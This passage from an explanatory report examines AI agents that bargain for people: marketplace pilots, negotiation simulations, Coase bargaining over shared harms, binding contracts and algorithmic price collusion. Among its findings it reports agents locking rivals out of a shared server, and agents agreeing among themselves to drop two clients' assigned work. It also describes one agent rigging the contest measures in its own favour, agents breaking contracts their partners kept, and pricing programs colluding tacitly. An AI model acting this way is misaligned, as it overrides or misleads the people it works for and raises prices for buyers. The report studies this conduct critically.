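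The main factors in the experiment together explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and the model's capability for 8%. The two patience values compared, 0.4 and 0.9, are also very far apart, and a smaller difference would presumably have had less effect.

Patience in these tests was a number in the prompt, and Liang and Xu point out that a principal can give its agent a number that doesn't match how much it really loses by waiting. Maya could tell her agent to bargain as if she had all year. This is probably the most realistic way for agents to change who wins, because people in a hurry often give themselves away and an agent can't reveal a deadline it doesn't know about. However, the tested agents had no reason to doubt each other's stated patience, and Tom's agent would have good reason to doubt Maya's. If every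 principal tells its agent to act patient, the advantage cancels out and the talks may take longer. The tested agents already needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory.

### Project Deal

The most direct evidence with real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week marketplace for 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025. The company's model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

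Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods based on only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, and they reviewed the results of all four before learning which. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

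Opus got better prices than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12–13% of the average price of $20.05. Some differences were much larger. A folding bicycle in need of repair went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. The total number of deals in the market may have risen by less, because Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals.

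If only the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68, and if only the buyer does, it falls by $2.45. If both upgrade, the two effects almost cancel, and the price rises by only $0.23. Each side therefore has a reason to buy the better model, but if both do, they trade at about the same price as before and both have to pay the company that sells the model. This is a prisoner's dilemma when the better model doesn't lead to any additional deals.

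Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus results while 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Real customers would probably find a bad deal even harder to spot, since they would see one result instead of four.

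Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on its chance of selling, the price it got or the price it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and these higher asking prices explained almost all of the difference.

Like most pilots, this one ran under favorable conditions, with colleagues spending money their employer had given them. All the agents ran on one company's models. Anthropic warns that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, so the price estimates may overstate its skill at haggling. The experiment included no people who haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether Haiku's users would have done better without an agent.

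In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. The company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its principal would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For goods like these, then, getting the right book may matter more than getting good terms for it.

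### What the winning agents do

Simulations show more clearly how some agents gain more than others. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations in which five models bought from and sold to one another and copies of themselves. The seller always named the first price, which helped sellers. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, taking 77.0% of the surplus as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took only 24.3% as a buyer.

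As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price fast enough to close 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides, so its hard bargaining lost it few deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but this didn't help it reach agreement, and it closed the smallest share of deals, 86.4%.

Some of o3's success came from deals that left the two parties worse off in total. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so they should not have made a deal. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, sellers running on GPT-4.1 sold below their own minimum 11.5% of the time. Suppose a seller who values a lamp at $50 sells it for $35 to a buyer who values it at $40. The buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15, for a combined loss of $10.

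Yale University, where most of the team works, featured what appears to be the same analysis in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). All five models were more than a year old by then, so the ranking is little help in choosing an agent today.

Newer tests suggest there may be no single ranking. Liang and Xu found the expected pattern within OpenAI's range: GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when it was the seller. The pattern broke down between companies, where a model that is good at finding valuable contracts can still be poor at getting its share of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both realised nearly all of the available surplus when bargaining with copies of themselves, but when they sold to other companies' best models, Gemini kept 47.9% of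 the surplus and Qwen only 27.3%.

The gap between strong and weak agents can also be small. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail negotiations simulated by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the two sides' agents were equally capable. The 12–13% effects in Project Deal may be larger because second-hand goods have no standard price to limit the haggling. But even 2% of the price is a bigger fraction of the gain. If Maya pays $81.60 instead of $80, she loses 8% of her $20 gain. Mistakes can cost much more. One buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to only $900 and bought it.

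Careful instructions may matter more than Project Deal suggests. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which entrants from over 40 countries wrote and repeatedly refined prompts for negotiating agents. The agents carried out more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, warmth helped, while aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but failed to reach agreement more often. A competitor who revises a prompt for days gives an agent much more guidance than a Project Deal participant who says "negotiate hard" in a short interview. The discount factors in Liang and Xu's prompts also gave agents specific information to act on.

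The success of warm agents is harder to reconcile with o3's extreme opening prices. One difference is that the competition included contracts with several terms as well as simple sales, as MIT Sloan describes. One side's gain is the other's loss when they negotiate only the price, but if delivery dates and guarantees are also open, each side can give up what it cares about least. A friendly exchange makes it easier to discover those priorities.

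Agents can also change their shares of the gains after signing a deal. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had agents negotiate catering contracts and then carry them out over several simulated weeks. In 16–90% of runs, agents broke agreements that their partners were keeping. Instructions or incentives to comply cut this to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents then earned less. Comparing agents by the terms they negotiate can therefore miss a large part of how the gains are divided.

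### When agents know each other's limits

An agent needs to know its principal's reservation price to bargain, but the other side can use that number against it if it learns it. One Project Deal agent looking for a bicycle announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. Revealing both sides' limits might at least seem to ensure that they never miss a worthwhile deal.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found that the opposite can happen. They tested ten models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers all submit prices at the same time, and no one could revise a price. Three buyers each wanted one unit of a good and three sellers each had one to sell. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking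 price. In one condition, each agent knew its own limit and how the buyers and the sellers ranked. In the other, it also knew everyone's exact limit.

| Model | Share of possible gains realised, ranks known | Share realised, exact limits known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

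The example of Maya and Tom shows how this could happen. If neither knows the other's limit, Maya might bid $85 and Tom might ask $70, and they trade at $77.50. If both know that there is $40 to divide, Maya might bid $65 and Tom might ask $95, each hoping to take most of it, so they don't trade. In the experiment, knowing the limits led sellers to ask for more with every model and buyers to offer less with all but one. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the auction still paired buyers and sellers who could have realised over 99% of the gains, but they missed trades because the buyers bid less than the sellers asked.

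Most of these tests paired copies of the same model, which might be especially likely to make the same mistake. But when Erdogan and colleagues mixed models, all six combinations also did worse with exact limits, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The one-shot rules are a more serious limitation, because Maya and Tom would normally get to make another offer.

With alternating offers, knowing the limits can make agreement more likely but the split less equal. When GPT-5.1 bargained with a copy of itself for up to four messages, knowing the exact limits raised the agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but made the splits far more lopsided. The split was most extreme with only two messages, an offer and a reply. A GPT-5.1 seller then took 97.3% of the surplus when it made the offer and 0.4% when it could only reply. Theory predicts this for selfish players, since refusing leaves the replying side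 with nothing. With six messages, the split became more balanced for most models, although Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they went first. In Liang and Xu's tests, which allowed up to ten rounds, going first made little difference.

Sharing more information was most useful where good deals were hard to find. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents swap goods that they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, knowing which one the other side preferred was often enough. When given exact values, several models pushed for exchanges that gave them more but reduced the total gain. With ten kinds, there were too many possible exchanges to guess, and exact values improved the results for nine of the ten models.

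A mediator could offer the benefits of disclosure without the two principals' agents having to see each other's values. In another version of the exchange, an agent that knew both sides' values proposed trades to maximise the total gain, and the result came close to the best achievable. However, the two sides have to trust the mediator, and a proposal that maximises the total gain can still give most of it to one side.

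### An expert for everyone, or a loss nobody notices

Optimists expect agents to give everyone an expert negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues describe a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced and patient people got better terms. Agents could most help people who dislike haggling or never learned how. In *PieArena* (2026), which compared AI agents with students at an elite business school, several agents matched or beat the students. The worst errors also seem to be getting rarer. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, but the strongest group never did when bargaining with copies of themselves.

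An agent that matches business students on average may still fail to use a particular principal's strengths. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators when one side had more power. The people adapted to their position, while the models kept making extreme offers regardless of their leverage. If Maya has found a second bicycle for $70, she needs an agent that will use that alternative when bargaining with Tom.

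Project Deal partly supports the pessimistic view that agents will turn differences in spending on models into losses that people don't notice, because Haiku's users got worse prices but rated their deals as equally fair. But cost probably wouldn't keep people from using a better model. At o3's list price of $8 per million output tokens, an extra 20,000 tokens would cost 16 cents, far less than the $2.68 a better agent earned on a typical item. Most shoppers could afford that. They are more likely to lose out because they don't know the model matters, or because an app chose it for them.

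Spending could matter more when it pays for specialised training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes training a mid-sized open model to bargain as a buyer.

That 2026 paper tested the trained buyer against a seller running on GPT-5.4, a model it had not been trained against. The trained buyer captured more than twice as much of the surplus as a GPT-5.4 buyer did, and never went over budget. A large retailer that negotiates with thousands of suppliers can spread the cost of such training over all of them, but a supplier that negotiates one contract a year can't. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with its suppliers. The widest gap may therefore be between organisations that bargain constantly and everyone who bargains with them occasionally, whichever AI subscription the occasional bargainers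 pay for.

The evidence so far shows that better agents often take more from weaker ones, but not that people with weaker agents are worse off than they would be with no agent. Testing that would be the most useful way to decide between the two views. An experiment could recruit strangers to trade real goods, record their reservation prices in advance, and randomly assign them to bargain for themselves, use a cheap agent or use an expensive one. It would also have to vary the other side's agent, because an upgrade is worth less when both sides make it. If people with cheap agents did better than those who bargained for themselves, even against expensive agents, the optimists would be largely right. If they did worse, the next step would be to show some of them what similar goods had sold for and see whether they switched agents.

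## Bargaining over harms and shared resources

Many activities harm people who had no say in them, and one way to protect those people is to let them bargain over the harm. A factory could pay its neighbours to put up with its smoke, or they could pay it to stop. People rarely make such deals today, partly because it takes so much work to find everyone the smoke reaches and get them to agree. If AI agents did that work, many of the people affected could take part in the bargaining.

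### The Coase theorem

Ronald Coase, who had explained firms by the cost of using markets, applied similar reasoning to harms in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a factory's smoke costs ten neighbouring households $15 a day each, or $150 in total, and a filter that stops the smoke costs $100 a day. The factory installs the filter whichever side holds the legal right. If the households have a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because paying them to accept the smoke would cost at least $150. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, both sides gain if the households pay it between $100 and $150 a day to install the filter.

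If the filter costs $200, the smoke continues whether or not households have a right to clean air. Households with that right would accept, say, $170 to put up with the smoke, which is cheaper for the factory than the filter. Households without it can't offer the factory enough to pay for the filter.

Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. It has four main conditions: the law makes clear who holds the right, bargaining costs nothing, the parties know what each outcome is worth to one another, and somebody enforces their agreement. When these hold, the parties will settle on the outcome with the largest total gain. That outcome will be the same whoever held the right to begin with, as long as holding it doesn't change how much people value clean air or smoke.

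The theorem is about the size of the total gain, not who gets it. With the $100 filter, the households pay nothing if they hold the right and at least $100 a day if they don't. Coase treated free bargaining as a benchmark rather than a description of real life, and he accepted that private bargaining fails when many people are involved.

### An agent for every neighbour

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could make such bargaining practical for thousands of people at once. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that charges diesel trucks for entering their street. A delivery truck's agent compares the street's total fees with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop their prices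 to clear the way. In another example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a collective price.

Krier objects to ordinary regulation because officials can't know how much each person minds a harm, so they write blunt rules. When Krier lived in London, residents tired of congestion got cars banned from the neighbourhood at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. With AI agents bargaining for them, taxi drivers could pay to cut through. Under Krier's proposal, people would settle some community questions by equal votes rather than by payment, and the state would still enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics.

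Agents would probably make bargaining over harms and shared resources much cheaper. But costless bargaining is only one of the Coase theorem's conditions, and meeting it doesn't ensure that the others hold.

### Who holds the right

The truck's agent has to pay the family only if the family has a right to keep diesel fumes out. If trucks have a right to use the street, the family has to pay them to stay away. Krier accepts that agents can't settle who has which right, calls this a constitutional choice, and proposes starting from the rights that existing law recognises and changing them democratically.

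This choice can affect the outcome as well as who pays. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and poor people can't pay much. Suppose each household near the factory would want $15 a day to accept the smoke but could afford only $8 a day to stop it. If the households hold the right, the factory buys the $100 filter. If the factory holds it, the households can raise only $80 and the smoke continues. Giving everyone an excellent free agent wouldn't change either result.

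In disputes over AI training, it is unclear what rights copyright gives creators to bargain with. Jurcys and Fenwick, who want agents to negotiate licences for individual creators, count about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders by April 2026 and cite a tally of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies. A novelist has little to sell an AI company unless the law requires permission to train a model on the novel. Until the courts decide whether it does, the two sides' agents have to bargain based on guesses about the ruling.

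Clear rights seem to matter for software that learns by trial and error too. The survey *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a proof that such agents may be unable to reach the best total outcome without property rights, because each ignores the costs it imposes on others. According to the survey, suitable payments between the agents restore a version of Coase's result.

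### When each side hides what a deal is worth

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile deals will fail even if bargaining is free, because each side has a reason to misstate what the deal is worth to it. Suppose a factory wants to run a night shift and the one household nearby has a right to quiet. The household's loss from the noise, c, and the factory's gain from the shift, v, are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each side knows only its own number, and a deal is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c.

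To complete every worthwhile deal, a scheme needs both sides to report honestly. The factory has no reason to lie if its payment doesn't depend on its own report, so it should pay c, the lowest value it could have reported and still got the deal. By the same reasoning, the household should receive v. If v is $60 and c is $40, the factory pays $40, the household receives $60, and someone else has to supply the missing $20. This shortfall always equals the gain from the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other payment arrangement eliminates the shortfall, as long as both sides are free to walk away.

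A scheme can pay for itself only by giving up the least valuable deals. Say a deal goes through only if v exceeds c by at least t. The factory then has to pay c + t and the household has to receive v − t, so the shortfall is v − c − 2t. Among the deals that go through, v − c averages t + (100 − t)/3. The scheme breaks even on average when

t + (100 − t)/3 = 2t,

which gives t = 25. The best voluntary, self-funding scheme therefore completes a deal only when the factory's gain exceeds the household's loss by at least $25. If values run from 0 to 1 instead of $0 to $100, the threshold is 1/4, and the scheme realises an average gain of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. Some 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones worth least.

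Simple bidding can do exactly this well. Suppose the two sides follow the rules of the double auction in the previous section, with each naming one price and any trade happening at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the factory offers two-thirds of v plus $8.33, and the household asks for two-thirds of c plus $25. If v is $60 and c is $40, the factory offers $48.33 and the household asks for $51.67. The offer is below the ask, so they don't make a deal, although both would gain at $50.

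Faster agents don't solve this problem, because slowness doesn't cause it. Krier suggests using cryptography to let agents combine people's preferences without revealing them. That would stop leaks, but it wouldn't stop a household from telling its own agent that the noise costs $70. An agent may struggle to get honest information even within one organisation. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, gives the example of a worker who hides how much a new part would speed up the job.

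Agents could help where they can check a claim. If the household's agent can prove from a noise meter and a work schedule that a night-shift nurse sleeps next to the factory wall, part of the household's loss is no longer private information. But easier bargaining can also remove evidence of what people want. One reader of Krier's essay replied on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, that the effort of overcoming a transaction cost can show what somebody really wants. A neighbour who spends an evening at a planning meeting presumably cares about the plan, but an objection is much weaker evidence of this when it comes from an agent that can object to everything without effort.

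For two parties, losing 16% of the possible gains is tolerable, and may well be better than applying a blunt rule. The losses can be far larger when a deal needs many people's agreement.

### Free riders and holdouts

If the factory has the right to emit smoke, the ten households can each pay $10 for the $100 filter and gain $5. But a household that pays nothing while the others cover the cost gains $15, so each has a reason to free ride by claiming that the smoke doesn't bother it. If four households do this, the other six will pay at most $15 each, or $90 in total, which isn't enough to buy the filter.

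Giving the households the right creates a different problem. Each household can block a deal, so each has a reason to hold out for a large share of the gain. Real differences in their losses make agreement even harder. Suppose a night shift is worth $750 to the factory and needs the consent of ten households, each of which loses somewhere between $0 and $100. Their losses total about $500, so the deal is almost certainly worthwhile. Yet if the factory offers its entire gain, $75 each, the chance that all ten accept is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. With two households and a gain of $150, the chance is 56%.

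The factory could offer more to the households that lose most, but then every household would claim to be one of them. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that, under fairly broad conditions, the chance of agreement under any voluntary, self-funding scheme falls towards zero as the group grows.

Krier's remedy for holdouts is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept for letting a developer build, software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, since exaggerating could prevent the deal but wouldn't raise their payment. This is wrong if every homeowner has to consent. Say three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total. The common price has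 to be $30,000 to satisfy the third homeowner, who can raise it to $38,000 by asking for that much, because the total of $114,000 is still within the developer's limit.

Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, and making any group that vetoes a project compensate those who would have gained from it. These measures would discourage holdouts, but only by making part of the scheme compulsory. A resident who really needs $1 million to accept the building would pay tax on $1 million to keep things as they are. A public authority would also have to set and collect the tax, which would bring back some of the regulation that agents were supposed to replace.

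Agents also don't seem to organise large groups well without help. Imas and Krishnan tested this with simple barter, in which each agent started with one good and wanted another. Small groups managed to trade, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped a little, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much. When Imas and Krishnan gave the agents an exchange with money, every trade succeeded. So easy communication was not enough, and the agents didn't invent the institution they needed. Bargaining over smoke is harder than barter because one deal has to suit everybody at once.

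Companies face the same problem with one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the sector. Suppose automating a job saves a firm $30 a day but takes $50 a day of spending out of a sector with ten equal firms. The firm bears only $5 of that loss, so it gains $25 a day by automating, whatever its rivals do. But if all ten firms automate one job each, each firm is $20 a day worse off, because it saves $30 and loses $50.

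Eight of these firms could agree to hold back from automating, since together they bear $40 of every $50 lost. But any member that broke the agreement would gain $25 per job, and the other seven would still do better to hold back than to automate together. In the general model, when M of N firms cooperate, their remaining excess automation is proportional to 1 − M/N, so it disappears only if every firm joins. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily observe how much their rivals automate, and that punishing a cheat afterwards doesn't undo the layoffs. They conclude that the main obstacle is each firm's incentive to defect, which would remain even if negotiating were free.

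Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider giving every worker an AI agent to bargain over severance pay. This would reduce the excess but not remove it, because most of the lost spending hurts rival firms, which aren't part of the negotiation. They favour a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes other firms, which is $45 in this example.

How serious the problem is depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they move into better-paid jobs, spending rises and the model implies that firms automate too slowly. The case against bargaining also assumes that firms can't sign a binding agreement. If agents could audit each firm's automation and collect penalties, cheating would become unprofitable, but firms would still gain by refusing to join. An agreement among all ten firms would also hurt customers whose income comes from elsewhere. Output in the basic model is fixed,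 so holding back automation raises the firms' profits by keeping prices up.

### Sharing a lake without binding promises

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents an early test of whether agents can manage a shared resource when they can talk but can't make binding agreements. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but a stock that falls below 5 tons never recovers.

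If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully each month and they take 600 tons in a year. If each catches 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two. They can empty the lake in the third month, for a total of 160 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53.3% of runs. Most models never did, and several used up everything in the first month. Discussion cut overuse by 21%. But when a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3% and the average catch nearly halved.

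Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents not working out the long-term effects of their catches. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also tells the agents the largest catch the lake can sustain. It may therefore have helped as much by sparing them the arithmetic as by appealing to fairness.

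These models are now old, and current ones should find the arithmetic easy. But better reasoning doesn't necessarily produce more cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four games in which each player gains by letting the others down, including the prisoner's dilemma. When they played each game once, with nothing to support cooperation, all six defected throughout. Unlike the GovSim agents, which often failed because they didn't understand their own interests, the CoopEval models understood theirs and acted on them.

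### What binding commitments add

A binding commitment changes each party's incentives. In the earlier example of two fishing boats, a boat that breaks the catch limit alone earns 7 while the other loses 3. Suppose both agents sign a contract requiring a boat that breaks the limit to pay 4 to a boat that keeps it.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
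| A breaks the limit | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each boat now does better by keeping to the limit, whatever the other does. This works even if the boats' operators don't trust each other and never meet again, but somebody has to observe the catches and collect the 4. Software could do both, for example by holding deposits from both boats and paying them out according to the recorded catch.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts like this with three other ways of supporting cooperation, which were repeating the game with the same partner, changing partners but showing each player the new partner's record, and using a mediator. A mediator is a program that players can let decide for them after reading its rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player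 also delegates.

Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners changed, which matters because agents in a large market will often deal with strangers. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which the models that earned more became more common, cooperation increased, so it didn't depend on the models being generous. Most of the models' written reasoning justified cooperating at least partly by self-interest.

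This is good evidence that commitments can solve the problem of incentives, but not that they solve bargaining among 10,000 residents. The games had two or three players, who knew one another's payoffs, had no dispute over rights and could rely on the rules to enforce any contract. The same contracts would also help two sellers keep to a price floor, since the buyers aren't players in that game.

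Real agents would have to write their own contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing otherwise. The agents can promise to provide chips for each other's moves, but can break these promises. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards.

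Without contracts, the agents failed to keep 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small open model. Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the agreed terms into code that made the payments automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay what it owed scored zero. These contracts raised the two agents' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

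A vague contract can be worse than none if the parties rely on it too much. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that a judge model interpreted at each move. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, but usually slightly too few for both agents to reach the goal. Agents with an ordinary-language contract arranged half as many of the extra trades they needed as agents with a coded one, often on the grounds that the contract already covered those trades.

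The contracts also changed who gained. On some boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other needed its help, much as the households need the cooperation of a factory that has a right to emit smoke. Contracts in code raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. The stronger agent's principal might ask why its agent got nothing for helping, even if the result looks fair. Another kind of contract let the agents share points instead of compensating each other for moves. On 39% of these boards, this contract entitled only one agent to any points from the other.

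These results come from two-player games with older or smaller models, most of which played each board only once. The agents could also foresee everything that mattered. Sajja and Zimmermann, whose catering agents often broke agreements that nobody enforced, found that agents wrote poor contracts when supplies were unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and the agents didn't add clauses for things going wrong unless told to. Making one of these poor contracts binding would lock one side into a loss.

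Agreements also need enforcement. Another reader, replying on the Cosmos Institute's site, warns that someone with a stronger agent could cheat the payment system, so a world of contracts would still favour the rich. Krier relies on automatic deposits and reputation for small deals and on the courts for the rest, but concedes that no outside court can hold the state to its promises. Bryan asks who would sign, and answer for, a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand. Binding commitments are probably the most useful thing agents can add to Coase's theorem, but they work best for small groups with clear rights and terms that a program can check.

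### Three agents and one server

In the conflict described earlier, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different language. The conflict shows what can happen when nobody has settled the rights in advance. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours a run. It counted a conflict as resolved by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to end it.

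Newer models were better at ending the conflict but not reliably better at avoiding it. Of the Mythos 5 runs, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after a lockout. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with older models never settled.

In many truces, the agents explained the misunderstanding, repaired the damage and asked a human to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they agreed instead to hold a contest and keep the best-performing version of the program. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments.

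The agents invented the contest themselves and treated its result as binding, which ended a wasteful fight. But if three clients had given those orders, two of them would have lost the work they asked for under an agreement made on their behalf that they never saw. The owner of the server could have prevented the conflict by saying beforehand who was allowed to change the program.

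## Price collusion between agents

The three agents on the shared server ended their fight with a truce. Sellers in a price war can also agree to stop competing, but buyers then pay higher prices. Whether sellers' agents would do this depends on how much they earn by competing and what happens to an agent that undercuts the agreed price.

### Bertrand competition

The standard model of price competition is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who proposed it in 1883. Sellers of an identical product set their prices at the same time, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie share the buyers equally. Suppose two shops each pay $10 for a kettle and could together sell 100 a day at $20. If both charge $20, each sells 50 and makes a profit of $500. If one charges $19.99, it sells all 100 and makes $999. The other shop then does better at $19.98, and they keep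 undercutting each other until the price is about $10, where neither shop gains by changing its price alone.

Two sellers are therefore enough for full competition in this model. Real products usually differ a little, so a shop that charges slightly more loses only some of its customers, and prices stop falling before they reach cost. Most of the experiments below use a market of this kind, in which each unit costs 1 to produce. Two competing sellers would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. Any price above 1.47 is supracompetitive.

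### How repetition sustains high prices

Shops that meet every day can punish each other for cutting prices. Suppose n equal sellers of an identical product charge the same high price and share a total profit of Π a day. If anyone undercuts, they all go back to selling at cost for good. Let δ be the sellers' discount factor, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model, with each round lasting a day. A seller that keeps its price up earns Π/n every day, which is worth (Π/n)/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts by a cent takes almost all of Π once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price up is at least as good when

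(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain collusion, and eight need at least 0.875. In a larger group, each seller has a smaller share to lose by cheating but can still take the whole market for a day.

Sellers that frequently change prices meet this condition easily. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a profit that arrives a day late keeps about 99.97% of its value, so in theory a cartel of more than 3,000 sellers could hold together. Real cartels are far smaller, partly because price cuts can go unnoticed for a while, whereas the model assumes that everyone sees them at once. If a cut goes unnoticed for k days, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is harder to meet. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes makes k very small, which is the main theoretical reason to expect more collusion when agents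 set prices.

However, the condition only shows that collusion can last. Selling at cost every day is also an equilibrium, and if the sellers are patient enough, any price between cost and the monopoly price is one too. The sellers still have to settle on one of these prices.

### Agreement, tacit collusion and mistakes

Sellers can collude explicitly, by discussing what price to set, or tacitly, without communicating, if each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut by cutting theirs. Prices can also be high by mistake, because the sellers haven't discovered that they would earn more by charging less.

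Buyers pay the same in all three cases, but a mistaken price should fall as soon as one seller tries a lower price and finds it more profitable, whereas the threat of retaliation keeps a tacitly collusive price in place. Researchers can tell the two apart by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the others react.

### Learning programs and petrol stations

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which software tries different prices, keeps updating its estimate of the long-run profit from each, and gradually settles on the best. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude, but they still charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds, which is the pattern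 of tacit collusion.

Other economists have since shown that Q-learning programs can also end up at high prices simply because they experimented too little, which would make those prices mistakes. There were also practical doubts, because the programs needed long and costly training and a competitor could easily exploit them, as *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out.

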